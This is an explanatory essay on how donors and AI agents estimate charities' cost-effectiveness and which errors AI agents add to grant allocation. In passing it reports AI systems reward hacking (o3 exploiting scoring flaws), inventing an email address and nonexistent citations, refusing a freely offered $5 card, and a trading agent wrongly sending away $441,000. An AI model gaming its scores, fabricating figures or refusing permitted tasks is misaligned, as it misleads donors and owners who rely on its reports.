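The rules so far compare models within a single calculation. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky argued for a looser approach, "cluster thinking". A person looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one supports, and weighs those conclusions by how robust each perspective is. By "robust" Karnofsky means roughly that the conclusion would survive more information and thought. In "sequence thinking", by contrast, the person builds one model, enters a best guess for every step and accepts the result.

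Cluster thinking limits how much any uncertain perspective can count. If a shaky argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, a cluster thinker gives the argument no more weight than if it had implied that animal welfare was only 10 times as promising.

Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, once for optimistic evidence and once for doubts about the organisation. They cut the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, for speculative figures, organisational doubts, expert opinion and the poor record of similar charities, which divides it by 8,000 in total. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other one, and it easily can be if it includes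 all the people who might ever live in space. A cluster thinker counts that result as one uncertain point in the space charity's favour, but chooses the vaccine charity because it has a strong and more reliable estimate, a better organisation, expert support and a better record.

Karnofsky gives several reasons to expect better decisions this way. One missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long chain of reasoning, and people who forget a step usually end up too optimistic. When nobody has foreseen most of an action's effects, expert opinion may be a better guide than a list of the foreseen ones. Successful forecasters also combine several models, and would suspect a coding error if one component differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion.

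The forecasting argument is weaker than it looks, because combining predictions differs from combining decisions. Suppose an agent gives 95% weight to models that put a programme at 5x and 5% to a model that puts it at 1,000x. The weighted average is about 55x, so the programme beats a reliable one at 10x. If each model's weight goes instead to the programme it rates higher, the reliable one wins by 95 to 5. Good forecasting records support averaging predictions, but the protection Karnofsky wants comes from limiting the weight of extreme conclusions.

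That limit also makes cluster thinkers slow to act on unlikely-sounding conclusions that are correct. Karnofsky admits he first resisted ideas that later seemed extremely important, including how much further money goes in poor countries. Cluster thinking is also harder to explain and check, and it can encourage conformity. Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking overall, for finding new ideas and understanding problems deeply, and he prefers cluster thinking mainly for the final choice between options.

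GiveWell still works partly this way. Its cost-effectiveness estimates are the most important factor in its decisions, but it also considers what trusted experts think of a programme, whether the reasons to expect success are convincing without the numbers, and whether the charity has good managers and a good track record. When GiveWell asked decision-makers in finance and philanthropy about their methods, none would rely entirely on a quantitative model. They worried that one bad assumption could mislead them.

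GiveWell treats a surprising result as a reason to investigate the model. If two programmes seem equally promising but the model's estimates are 20x for one and 10x for the other, its researchers look for the inputs that cause the gap and ask whether each difference is plausible, rather than simply cutting the first estimate to 15x. They may then change an input or their view of the programmes.

GiveWell admits that it has no settled way to weigh these outside factors consistently across grants. These factors also don't always help. GiveWell badly overestimated the number of dispenser users despite Evidence Action's good reputation. A strong reputation and favourable monitoring data can be wrong together, especially if the experts based their opinions on the same monitoring reports.

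### What an agent would need to imitate it

An allocating agent could imitate part of this with fixed voting weights. For A and B, it might give the cost-effectiveness model 40% of the vote and give 20% each to a second evaluator, the charities' track records and expert opinion. If the model ranks A higher and the other three sources rank B higher, the agent chooses B by 60 to 40. If a misplaced decimal point then multiplies A's estimate by 100, an agent that maximises expected value will value A at about 2,000x and give it all the money. The voting agent will still choose B, because the model has only 40% of the vote.

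The agent should change the weights when it gets better evidence. If independent surveyors confirmed A's user numbers, the agent might raise the model's share of the vote to 70%, and A would win. This follows Karnofsky's advice that people who want to persuade a cluster thinker should make their argument less uncertain, not just show that it has no obvious flaws.

The agent would need independent perspectives. Two evaluators who take their death rates from the same source should share a vote on anything that depends on those rates, and an expert who has only read GiveWell's report adds little to it. The agent would also need information that charities and evaluators often don't publish, such as whether a manager has handled past problems honestly. A language model can summarise a charity's reputation from public text, but that reputation may mostly reflect how well the charity communicates.

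Finally, the agent would need a record of how often each perspective was right about past grants, and few funders have one. Until it has that record, its weights are judgements. It should write them down before it sees the estimates, as it should with a prior.

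## Which errors AI agents add

An AI agent can make every mistake described so far, just as a person with a spreadsheet can, but it also adds others. It may read the same few sources as every other agent, move money at the same time as they do, and compare far more programmes than a person would. People have observed parts of this, and the rest is inference from how agents work.

| Error | What people have observed | What is still inferred |
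|---|---|---|
| Shared sources | Models from different companies often name the same evaluators and charities | AI-directed gifts will repeat those evaluators' mistakes |
| Crowding | Chatbots favour the same few shares when asked to invest | Agents will overfill a charity's funding gap |
| Wider search | Hard selection on an imperfect score can make results worse | Agents that compare more programmes will overestimate the winner by more |
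| Gaming | Charities can buy help with how AI systems describe them | Charities will bend their cost-effectiveness figures too |
| Bad figures and unstable choices | An agent made up an email address, and the format of a task changes models' choices | How often this sends a real grant to the wrong place |

### Agents that have chosen a charity

In 2025, as part of its AI Village experiment, the website AI Digest gave four AI agents a computer each and a shared chat room, and told them to choose a charity and raise money for it. AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, an AI-written summary that the site warns may contain mistakes, reports that the agents settled on Helen Keller after a brief look at GiveWell's figures. On the first day, Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted a cost of "$3,500 per life saved" for vitamin A. This looks like the literal reading of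 GiveWell's table from the first section, which favors the charity with the lowest cost per life. The agents later added Malaria Consortium, but only because some European donors couldn't give to an American charity.

Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller and $503 for Malaria Consortium. At GiveWell's published costs, those donations would save about half a life.

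AI Digest repeated the experiment in 2026 with much more capable models, which raised only $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes this mainly to a smaller audience, since viewers had given most of the money the year before. The agents also promoted their fundraiser mostly to other AI agents. On one small blogging platform, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

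This time the agents chose Doctors Without Borders. In a forum post, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) called the charity's work one of the highest-impact uses of donations "according to EA-aligned analysis". (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good.) The post didn't cite any such analysis, and Doctors Without Borders isn't in GiveWell's table. The 2025 agents at least had a number that someone could check. Two fundraisers are too few to show a trend, but they show that a more capable agent won't necessarily give better reasons.

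Other trials let agents spend money themselves. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues offered eleven agents a $5 prepaid card to spend however they liked. Seven refused, some because they suspected fraud, and one stalled. The other three donated the money to the Wikimedia Foundation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Doctors Without Borders, although the prompt hadn't mentioned charity. The researchers wrote the paper for a humorous computer science conference and ran each setup once, so the result is closer to an anecdote than a measurement.

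The most ambitious trial is zooidfund, a platform where anyone can post a request for money and donors' AI agents decide which requests to fund. *Practice makes perfect*, a post by its founder, explains that the agents follow their owners' priorities and pay recipients directly. The requests come from real people, but so far the founder owns all the active agents and says the experiment is too small to support conclusions. Agents also pay a cent each time they open a campaign's supporting evidence. The fee discourages bulk copying of sensitive documents, but it also adds a small cost to checking a claim.

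None of these trials measured what the donations achieved, so they show that agents can pick a charity and sometimes pay it, but not whether the agents pick well.

### Many models, few sources

If a donor asks several AI models where to give and they all learned the answer from GiveWell, the models' agreement adds no evidence beyond GiveWell's own recommendation.

On 9 May 2026 a forum user asked ten configurations of seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI where they would donate if they had money to spare. Eight of the ten put effective global health programmes first. Seven of the ten answers drew on ideas or organisations from effective altruism, such as GiveWell. The user also asked for the morally best jobs, and all ten answers drew on the movement's work.

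This was a small, informal test, and the answers depended partly on who asked and how. The user was in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a private chat window doesn't always hide account settings from a model. Someone else asked the money question without a personal account and got similar answers. But when the user's mother, who gives mostly to local and Catholic charities, asked three free chatbots in her own words, effective altruism had less influence on the replies. Another reader told Gemini about taking a child to hospital, asked how to help other parents, and saw no such influence in a couple of attempts.

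Two other people spent an hour on a similar test in January 2026. They put six searches to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and used their own judgement to score each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched evidence-based recommendations. "What are the best charities in the world" scored 4.3 on average, and the answers reliably included GiveWell and the Against Malaria Foundation. "What are the best non-profits in Africa" scored 2.2, partly because Gemini and Grok treated "best" as "largest", and "how can i help animals" scored 1.3. Models seem to converge on GiveWell when a donor asks about charities in general, but much less when the donor names a place or a cause.

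Everything PR's *Charity Navigator vs GiveWell* has a larger count, covering more than 600 answers from five AI search tools, but it comes from a public relations trade site with a stake in the result. In global health and poverty, four charities (the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly, Helen Keller and Malaria Consortium) received 77% of the mentions. Across all causes, Doctors Without Borders came first with 14%, which may help explain why it keeps appearing in the trials. Everything PR's *How Nonprofits Win the AI Answer Box* describes the site's shares as estimates from "modeled testing", so the exact percentages don't deserve much weight.

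Models don't always agree with each other, either. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude 215 commercial prompts asking for product recommendations. Only about 35% of the brands that either model recommended appeared on both lists. Repeating a prompt with the same model gave an overlap of just 50% to 61%, so part of the disagreement was random. The results may differ for charities because so few organisations publish cost-effectiveness estimates, but nobody seems to have run the same comparison for them.

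The discount formula can show how much false agreement matters. Suppose five models each estimate a programme at 24x with an error spread of 4x, and the agent's prior is 8x, also with a spread of 4x. If the five errors are independent, their average has a spread of 1.8x, and the agent should keep 83% of the gap between the estimate and the prior, which gives a discounted value of 21.3x. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because the models read the same page, the average has a spread of 3.8x, and the agent should keep 52% of the gap, which gives 16.3x. One model alone would give 16x, so the other four raise the discounted value by only 0.3x.

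When AI agents rely on the same source, a mistake in it can mislead all of them. Before the independent surveys, any number of agents could have read GiveWell's estimate for chlorine dispensers, agreed with it, and all been wrong. Sharing a source does no harm when the source is right, and an agent that repeats GiveWell's advice will probably do better than one that picks a charity by how famous it is.

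When several models give identical figures, or their citations lead back to one page, they may all be repeating one estimate. An agent should trace each figure to whoever first calculated it, and count those people rather than the models.

### Crowding

A cost-per-outcome estimate holds only until the programme's funding gap is filled. Suppose a donor has $10 million to divide between two programmes. A bed-net programme is worth 16x for its first $4 million and 6x after that, while a vaccination programme is worth 12x throughout.

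| Allocation | Nets | Vaccination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to nets | $4 million at 16x, $6 million at 6x | Nothing | 10x |
| All to vaccination | Nothing | $10 million at 12x | 12x |
| Divided at the gap | $4 million at 16x | $6 million at 12x | 13.6x |

The donor who follows the highest estimate does worst, and would have done better by giving everything to the programme with the lower one.

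A single large donor would probably notice the gap. If 1,000 people each give an agent $10,000 to donate instead, each agent will see nets at 16x and be right that $10,000 is too small to change the figure. But if all the agents give to nets on the same day, the average will still fall to 10x, and no owner could find a mistake by reading their own agent's reasoning.

Agents that run on the same few models and read the same table might crowd a charity within hours of an update. Human donors can crowd a charity too, but their donations are more spread out because they read different newspapers and give at different times of year.

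GiveWell would offset some of this. If it had planned to fill the $4 million gap and agents gave $3 million first, it could give the remaining $1 million and send its other $3 million elsewhere. But it can't redirect more than it planned to give, so if agents sent $10 million, $6 million would still be beyond the gap. The charity might keep that money for the following year instead of spending it at 6x, in which case the harm would mostly be delay.

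Nobody has reported agents crowding a charity, and they probably don't direct enough money yet to cause it. Candid's *How AI tools affect online giving* reports that 4.5% of 1,728 surveyed donors use AI to find and research causes. AI tools brought only 2% of the traffic to the nonprofit websites it studied between January and October 2025, though that was a 1,000% increase on the year before.

The nearest evidence is from investing. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) describes a working paper in which researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to manage imaginary household savings. All four recommended a small number of assets and favoured large technology companies that got a lot of media attention. If chatbots pick charities in the same way, the money will go to the charities that people write about most. When too many people buy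 a share, its price rises, which the next buyer can take as a warning, but a charity's published estimate of 16x stays the same until someone recalculates it.

Overfunding would show up as growing reserves, or as a charity expanding into areas it had previously ranked lower. The simplest way to avoid it is to ask the charity or evaluator how large the funding gap is today, and to give to a pooled fund if nobody knows. GiveWell, for example, can hold money in its funds and send it wherever a gap remains.

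Agents could also divide the money by choosing at random. If each of the 1,000 agents gave to nets with a probability of 40% and to vaccination otherwise, nets would receive between about $3.7 million and $4.3 million in 95% of cases, without any agent contacting another. But somebody would have to know that $10 million is coming to work out the 40%, and nobody currently collects that information.

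### A wider search

An agent can read 1,000 evaluations in the time a person needs for ten, and the expected overestimate for the top programme grows with the number of programmes compared. A wider search still finds better programmes on average, as shown in the section on the optimizer's curse, but the agent has to discount the top programme's estimated cost-effectiveness more.

Agents can also widen the search by estimating the same programme many times. An agent might try ten sets of assumptions for each of ten programmes and keep the version of each that looks most convincing. If that tends to be the most favourable version, the agent is in effect choosing from 100 estimates instead of ten.

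Suppose ten programmes are each truly worth 10x, and every version of an estimate has an independent error with a spread of 0.6 on the log scale. If the agent produces one version per programme, the top-ranked programme will appear to be worth 25x. If it produces ten versions per programme and keeps the highest, the top-ranked programme will appear to be worth 45x. If it averages the ten on the log scale, the figure will be about 13x. Producing more versions can therefore make the estimate much worse or much better, depending on how the agent uses them. Real versions would share many inputs, so both effects would be smaller.

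This is a deduction from probability, and nobody has measured it in an agent that allocates donations. The AI Village agents searched too little, settling on a charity after a brief discussion. But it would be easy to build an agent that searches too much, because each additional search takes little effort and seems diligent.

One sign that a winning estimate may be too high is that it drops when a fresh copy of the agent recalculates it without seeing the first answer. An agent should also record every estimate it compared, including discarded versions, because the discount to apply to the winner depends on how many there were, and the owner usually sees only the winner.

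### Gaming

None of the errors covered so far in this section involve anyone trying to mislead an agent. But charities need donations, so they have good reason to care about what agents read.

Search results can redirect gifts. Giving Compass' *The Search Algorithm Decides Which Nonprofits Survive* describes a trial of its own charity search platform in which two groups of donors gave almost identical amounts but chose different organisations. Dunckelman and Pfeifer argued in *The New Nonprofit Visibility Gap* in October 2026 that AI is narrowing the ways donors find nonprofits. A charity left out of a short AI answer may lose donors who would once have found it in a long list of links.

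Nonprofits can now get help with how AI systems present them. The NonProfit Times' *Moore, Bonterra Unveil AI-Driven Fundraising Tools* (2026) reports that the marketing company Moore sells a service meant to improve how AI platforms describe and recommend nonprofits. Penn State Extension's *Improving Nonprofit Visibility in AI Responses* offers free advice, such as keeping information accurate across platforms and encouraging positive reviews. Everything PR tells charities to publish cost-per-outcome estimates on pages that AI systems can easily read.

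Most of this is harmless, and some of it is useful. Donors benefit when a charity publishes what its work costs. But an agent may trust a figure because it is clearly laid out, which has no bearing on whether it is true. In the January 2026 test, ChatGPT based much of one answer on a single charity-ranking page from a website of doubtful quality. The testers suspected that the page's plain-English web address and clear headings were part of the reason.

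A charity could game an estimate without lying. Suppose a programme is truly worth 8x, and its staff choose the most favourable defensible value for three inputs, each 20% too high. The estimate becomes 8 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or 13.8x, which puts the programme ahead of a rival honestly estimated at 12x.

Charities may change what they do as well as what they publish. Novikau, a humanitarian worker who is developing zooidfund, describes a familiar failure in foreign aid, in which training makes an organisation better at satisfying donors' requirements instead of better at delivering. In the worst case, the organisation becomes easier to fund and less effective. AI agents could make this worse if they reward whoever leaves the best digital trail. This is still a prediction, with no documented case of a charity distorting a cost-effectiveness estimate to attract AI-directed money.

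AI training provides better evidence that a measure becomes less reliable when it is optimized. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested the effect of imperfect predictions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model's ratings as the true scores and trained smaller models to imitate them. As they selected answers more strictly by the smaller models' scores, those scores kept rising, but the true scores rose at first and later fell.

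When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest imitation score, the true score roughly followed this curve:

true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and it grows slowly with n. It is the square root of the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) described in the previous section. α is the benefit of selecting at all, and β is how quickly the imitation goes wrong. The true score is highest when d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for instance, the peak would come at d = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers, and choosing from more would lower the true score.

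Those models were small by today's standards, and nobody has estimated α or β for charities. Later work suggests that capable models can still raise a score without serving its purpose, sometimes by manipulating the scoring itself. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 exploited flaws in the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. An agent judged by estimated lives saved per dollar could similarly raise its score by choosing generous assumptions, which may be easier than finding a better charity.

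Estimates may have been gamed if they improve while independent surveys show no change in the programme, or if an unusual number of them land just above a funder's bar. An agent should treat a charity's own figure as unverified and look for a measurement by someone who doesn't gain from the result. The agent could game estimates too, so it shouldn't be able to edit the ones its owner uses to judge it.

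### Old, invented and misread figures

An agent can also make mistakes when the estimate is sound. It may recall an old version, make up a missing number or misread what it finds.

An agent that answers from memory may use outdated figures, such as GiveWell's old 8x bar. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 14,000 real conversations with models that could search the web. Google's Gemini gave 34% of its answers without explicitly fetching any page, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave 24% of its answers that way. These are older models, and many questions don't need a search.

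Models can also invent missing information. In the AI Village, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank donors by email, wrote the message and made up an address to send it to. According to Tekofsky, a person had to point out that the address wasn't real.

An invented number would be harder to catch, because a guessed death rate looks the same as a real one in a spreadsheet. A cost-effectiveness model also has many inputs, so even an agent that rarely guesses may invent one of them. Suppose an agent needs five figures that it doesn't know, and has a 10% chance of guessing each one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. If the guesses are independent, it has a 41% chance of inventing at least one figure.

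A mistake in the donor's question can also mislead an agent. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about the day's news. Many of the chatbots answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but they did much worse when a question rested on a slightly false premise. A donor who asks "Which programmes just miss GiveWell's 8x bar?" wrongly assumes that the bar is still 8x, and an agent that accepts this will list programmes that GiveWell would now fund.

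Misreading its own accounts may be the most expensive mistake an agent can make. In February 2026, a man asked Lobstar Wilde, an experimental trading agent, for a small amount of cryptocurrency to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire $441K Memecoin Holdings* reports that the agent sent him tokens worth roughly $441,000. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the error to a crash that erased the agent's memory of its balance, so it mistook everything it owned for a recent purchase. Both outlets cover the cryptocurrency trade. The agent wasn't built to give to charity, but the incident shows what can happen when nothing outside the model limits a payment.

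To guard against these errors, an agent should store each figure with its source, date and unit, and leave the figure blank if it has no source. Ordinary software should enforce the spending limit, because a model that has lost track of its balance can't be relied on to stay within the limit.

### Choices that change with the wording

An agent may have every figure right and still choose differently when someone rephrases the task. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with 14 models and 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. The appeals varied in the reason the person needed money and in the claimant's name, which was chosen to suggest race and gender. Lukk asked the models to rate one appeal from 1 to 5, rank several, or divide $10,000 among several.

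The models favoured different groups depending on the task. They slightly favoured Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants over white ones when they rated appeals one at a time. When they ranked appeals side by side, they put Asian claimants slightly behind white ones, and perhaps Hispanic claimants too, though that result could be chance. The effects were less than a tenth of a point in the ratings and less than a tenth of a rank in the rankings.

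Models divided the money more evenly when the comparison between races was obvious. The typical model always gave equal shares when the appeals were identical except for names that suggested different races. When the appeals also described different situations, it gave equal shares only 2% of the time, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

The reason for needing money mattered much more. Models gave people whose trouble came from outside causes, such as being laid off, $469 more on average than people who had made a choice that went badly. People who had made such a choice received $691 more than people with a stigmatised problem such as drinking. Among people with a stigmatised problem, those who mentioned taking steps to recover received $795 more than those who didn't. These patterns were consistent across tasks. In surveys, people judge claimants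 in much the same way, but a donor who wants to help whoever needs it most may not want an agent to copy those judgments.

Lukk suggests that the models may have split the money equally because they recognised a test, though equal shares are also correct when only the names differ. Either way, an owner who tests an agent on two nearly identical charities may see it split the money evenly, then behave quite differently on a real list. The benchmark covers individual appeals in an American setting, so it can't show whether models treat programmes with published estimates the same way.

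An agent's memory of its owner can affect its choice of charity as much as the prompt does. In the $5 experiment, a ChatGPT agent using a security researcher's account gave to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends digital rights, and explained that this suited the researcher's field. With memory switched off, the same agent gave to Doctors Without Borders. Cesarano and colleagues ran each version only once, so chance could explain the difference. Some donors would want an agent to consider their interests, but not those who asked for the most good per dollar.

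An AI agent can influence an allocation even when people make the decision themselves. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss in groups of three how to divide money among charities, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. In the larger of two studies, each group held three discussions in random order, two with an AI facilitator and one without. With a facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 or 3.8 percentage points less, depending on the facilitator's instructions, although neither set of instructions told it to favour or oppose any charity. Transcripts suggest that the facilitator's summaries repeated unusual proposals and made them seem more legitimate. The shift was found in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. Participants preferred having a facilitator even though it didn't significantly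 improve agreement, so a donor's satisfaction is a poor test of whether an AI adviser was neutral.

An owner can check for this kind of instability before paying by having the agent repeat the decision several times, with the charities in a different order, the question reworded and its memory switched off. The agent should both rank the charities and divide the money among them. If nets rank first but vaccination gets most of the money, the choice probably depends on the wording of the question rather than on the evidence, and a person needs to review it.

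## How to check an estimate before and after paying

Nobody can review every figure that an agent reads, but AI systems can do part of the checking. They have become good at finding mistakes in documents, though somebody still has to visit the villages where a charity works to find mistakes that only show up there.

### GiveWell's trial of AI critics

Between May and September 2025, GiveWell asked AI models to criticise its research on six kinds of programme: water chlorination, treatment of acute malnutrition, syphilis screening in pregnancy, malaria vaccines, seasonal malaria medicine and bed nets. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the method. An AI tool wrote a 15-to-20-page summary of the academic literature. Staff then gave a model this summary and GiveWell's own reports, and told it to think of 20 to 30 criticisms, drop any that the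 reports already covered, and keep the 15 most important. They tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful.

Each area took about 75 minutes of staff time, most of it spent reading the output. About 15% of the criticisms were useful. The others were based on misunderstandings or were unlikely to affect GiveWell's conclusions. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that better models had raised the useful share to around 30%.

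GiveWell lists 17 issues found by the models that its teams thought worth considering further. Staff already knew about 11 of them but had left them out of the material they gave the models, so the models had found real problems without help. The other six were new to GiveWell, roughly one for every 75 minutes of staff time, not counting the time needed to investigate them.

One of the new issues concerned malnutrition. Programmes weigh children on admission, when they are at their thinnest, and again when they leave. Some children would have gained weight without treatment, so the difference overstates the programme's effect. GiveWell agrees that this probably inflates its estimate, although the estimate also leaves out some benefits, such as the antibiotics children receive. For bed nets, which GiveWell has studied for years, the AI models rarely identified anything its researchers hadn't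 considered.

The models also invented evidence. One reasonably argued that free chlorine might make local officials slower to build piped water systems, but cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that don't exist. Models often claimed without a solid basis that a problem "could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15-25%", perhaps because they couldn't work with GiveWell's large spreadsheets. An agent that adjusted an estimate by such a percentage would make it worse while appearing careful.

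GiveWell found that the models were no help in filtering their own criticisms. Requiring many citations at the start made the ideas worse, so researchers got better results by asking for sources once a criticism looked credible. GiveWell hasn't rigorously compared using AI critics with spending the same 75 minutes reading studies. Its impression was that they were worth the time for syphilis treatment but not for nets or vaccination. It expected a first review by AI to be worthwhile in almost all areas by the end of 2026.

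### Whether the models were to blame

A software developer thought GiveWell had drawn the wrong lesson. *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* argues that the trouble came from giving one model all the documents and asking it to do everything at once. The developer built an alternative with six stages:

1. A "decomposer" splits the research into separate questions.
2. An investigator works on each question, with a note of what GiveWell's model already adjusts for.
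3. A verifier looks for evidence for each claim.
4. A "quantifier" runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much the result would change.
5. Two agents argue for and against each criticism.
6. The last stage writes up whatever survives.

On water chlorination, 30 of 31 criticisms passed the verifier, and 28 remained after the argument. The developer reports no invented sources and a cost of about $30. Four findings were rated critical, including that the parasite *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine and that people use less chlorine over time.

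The pipeline's pass rate of 28 out of 31 isn't comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because GiveWell's researchers judged whether a criticism was useful to them, while the pipeline judged its own output. The developer admits that the high pass rate may mean the filters are too lenient. The pipeline also used Claude, while GiveWell had preferred ChatGPT, and a commenter pointed out that the difference in model could explain some of the improvement. Another commenter worried that GiveWell's own analysis had leaked into the results. The pipeline's materials did include GiveWell's published AI output, which had already raised the *Cryptosporidium* problem. A fair test would have GiveWell's staff rate criticisms from both methods without knowing which method produced each one.

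The developer was probably right about the design, though. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, and that this works better than its first attempt. Two features of the six-stage pipeline are worth copying in any case. One agent suggests problems and a different one looks for the evidence, which makes an invented source easier to catch. Code calculates the effect on the estimate, so nobody has to trust a percentage that a model made up.

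### Finding errors in models and papers

Spreadsheet errors are easier to check for, because whether a formula refers to the right cell doesn't depend on anyone's views about malaria. GiveWell said in August 2026 that its AI checking tool, with human oversight, catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models that staff used to have to find through tedious review, but it gave no success rate. It reported "more limited success" with AI criticism of its research, although two months earlier one of its programme directors had said that AI models were much better than before at spotting possible flaws.

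The best measurements of how well AI systems find errors come from a neighbouring field. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measures AI systems' recall, the share of real errors they find, in papers that evaluate public policies. Early in 2025, recall was around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July 2026 OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The price of a given level of recall has also fallen sharply.

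The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error, and it falls when a paper has several. Even without that fall, a checker that finds each error 90% of the time will find all five errors in a paper only 59% of the time. The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show when a person could skip the review, so an owner shouldn't let an agent decide which of its estimates need checking.

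Spreadsheets were harder for the models of early 2026. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), average accuracy on questions about investment funds fell from 86.2% on the easiest file to 48.6% on the largest. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tested models on longer business tasks, including finding faults. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 34.89% right. Stronger models have since replaced those, but *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (August 2026) found that recent models still struggled to detect errors in financial documents.

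Shorter models should be easier to check. GiveWell's main model for bed nets has 225 lines, and GiveWell thinks such complexity led to at least two errors. It now publishes versions of 15 to 25 lines for its top charities. An agent can rebuild the short version in code, compare its result with the published multiple, and look for the reason if they differ.

The mistake in the estimate for chlorine dispensers was in the reported number of users, not the arithmetic, so an AI checker would have passed the estimate even if it caught every error that can be found by reading the documents.

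### AI forecasts

Some inputs, such as what another funder will do, are forecasts, and AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people in some tests. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, a gap small enough to be chance (p = 0.935). *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute) reaches a similar conclusion about another benchmark, which compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

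Metaculus warns that finding no difference in the spring doesn't show a tie. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so an agent that averages every model it can find may do worse than one that averages a few good ones.

Forecasting questions also differ from charity estimates in that the answers are later published, which matters more than the scores. A typical question in the spring tournament asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, a number that Tesla publishes. Someone who builds a bot can test it on hundreds of such questions and fix whatever fails. But nobody can count the deaths that a net campaign prevented, because that depends on how many children would have died without it. Forecasters who are consistently wrong about such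 effects may never find out.

Some parts of an estimate can be checked, such as the cost per child or the number of households with chlorine in their water. Sometimes it is even possible to check what other funders would have done. In its 2023 red teaming, GiveWell proposed looking back at campaigns it had nearly funded, to see whether someone else paid for them and how long that took. It has since postponed most of its work on other funders so that it can deal with cuts in American aid. An agent could follow up on programmes it turned down, at very little cost, and use the results to test its forecasts.

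### When a check is worth its price

Field checks cost money that could have gone to a programme. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between A, the chlorine programme, which is worth 24x or 8x depending on the charity's count of its users, and B, which is worth 16x. If A's two values are equally likely, the agent can expect 16x from its $10 million with either programme.

Now suppose a survey would settle how many users A really has. Half the time, the survey would confirm the count, and the agent would fund A at 24x. The other half, it would fund B at 16x. The average is 20x. If c is the cost of the survey in millions of dollars, and the agent has to pay for it out of the $10 million, the survey breaks even when

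20 × (10 − c) = 16 × 10

which gives c = 2. The agent should therefore pay up to $2 million for the survey.

The survey is worth less if the agent already leans strongly one way.

| Chance that A is worth 24x | Choice without a survey | Expected return without it | Expected return with it, before its cost | Most the survey is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | B | 16x | 17.6x | $0.9 million |
| 50% | Either | 16x | 20x | $2 million |
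| 80% | A | 20.8x | 22.4x | $0.7 million |
| 95% | A | 23.2x | 23.6x | $0.2 million |

GiveWell spent about $900,000 on outside surveys of Evidence Action's water programmes. Surveys at that price are worth buying for budgets above $4.5 million in the 50% case, about $12.6 million in the 80% case and about $53 million in the 95% case. GiveWell's grant for the dispensers was about $65 million. If its options had looked like A and B, the surveys would have been worth buying before the grant even if GiveWell had been 95% sure of the user numbers.

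Sometimes a check isn't worth its cost. GiveWell considered paying for surveys of vitamin A deficiency but decided against it because each would cost $1.5 million to $4 million per country, too much for the amount it might spend on supplements in any one country. Even in the 50% case above, a $4 million survey makes sense only for a budget of more than $20 million. GiveWell is looking at cheaper ways to get the same information, such as testing existing blood samples.

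A real survey can also be wrong. If it was right about A only 80% of the time, the expected return would be 18.4x and the survey would be worth up to $1.3 million. If its interviewers visited only households on the charity's own list of users, it might confirm the count even if the count was wrong. Such a survey is worth nothing, because the agent would make the same choice after every result.

Waiting for the survey also reduces how much good the money does. If a year's delay makes every dollar 10% less useful, the 20x in the example falls to 18x, which is still better than 16x. At 20%, it falls to 16x, so the survey brings no net benefit even if it is free.

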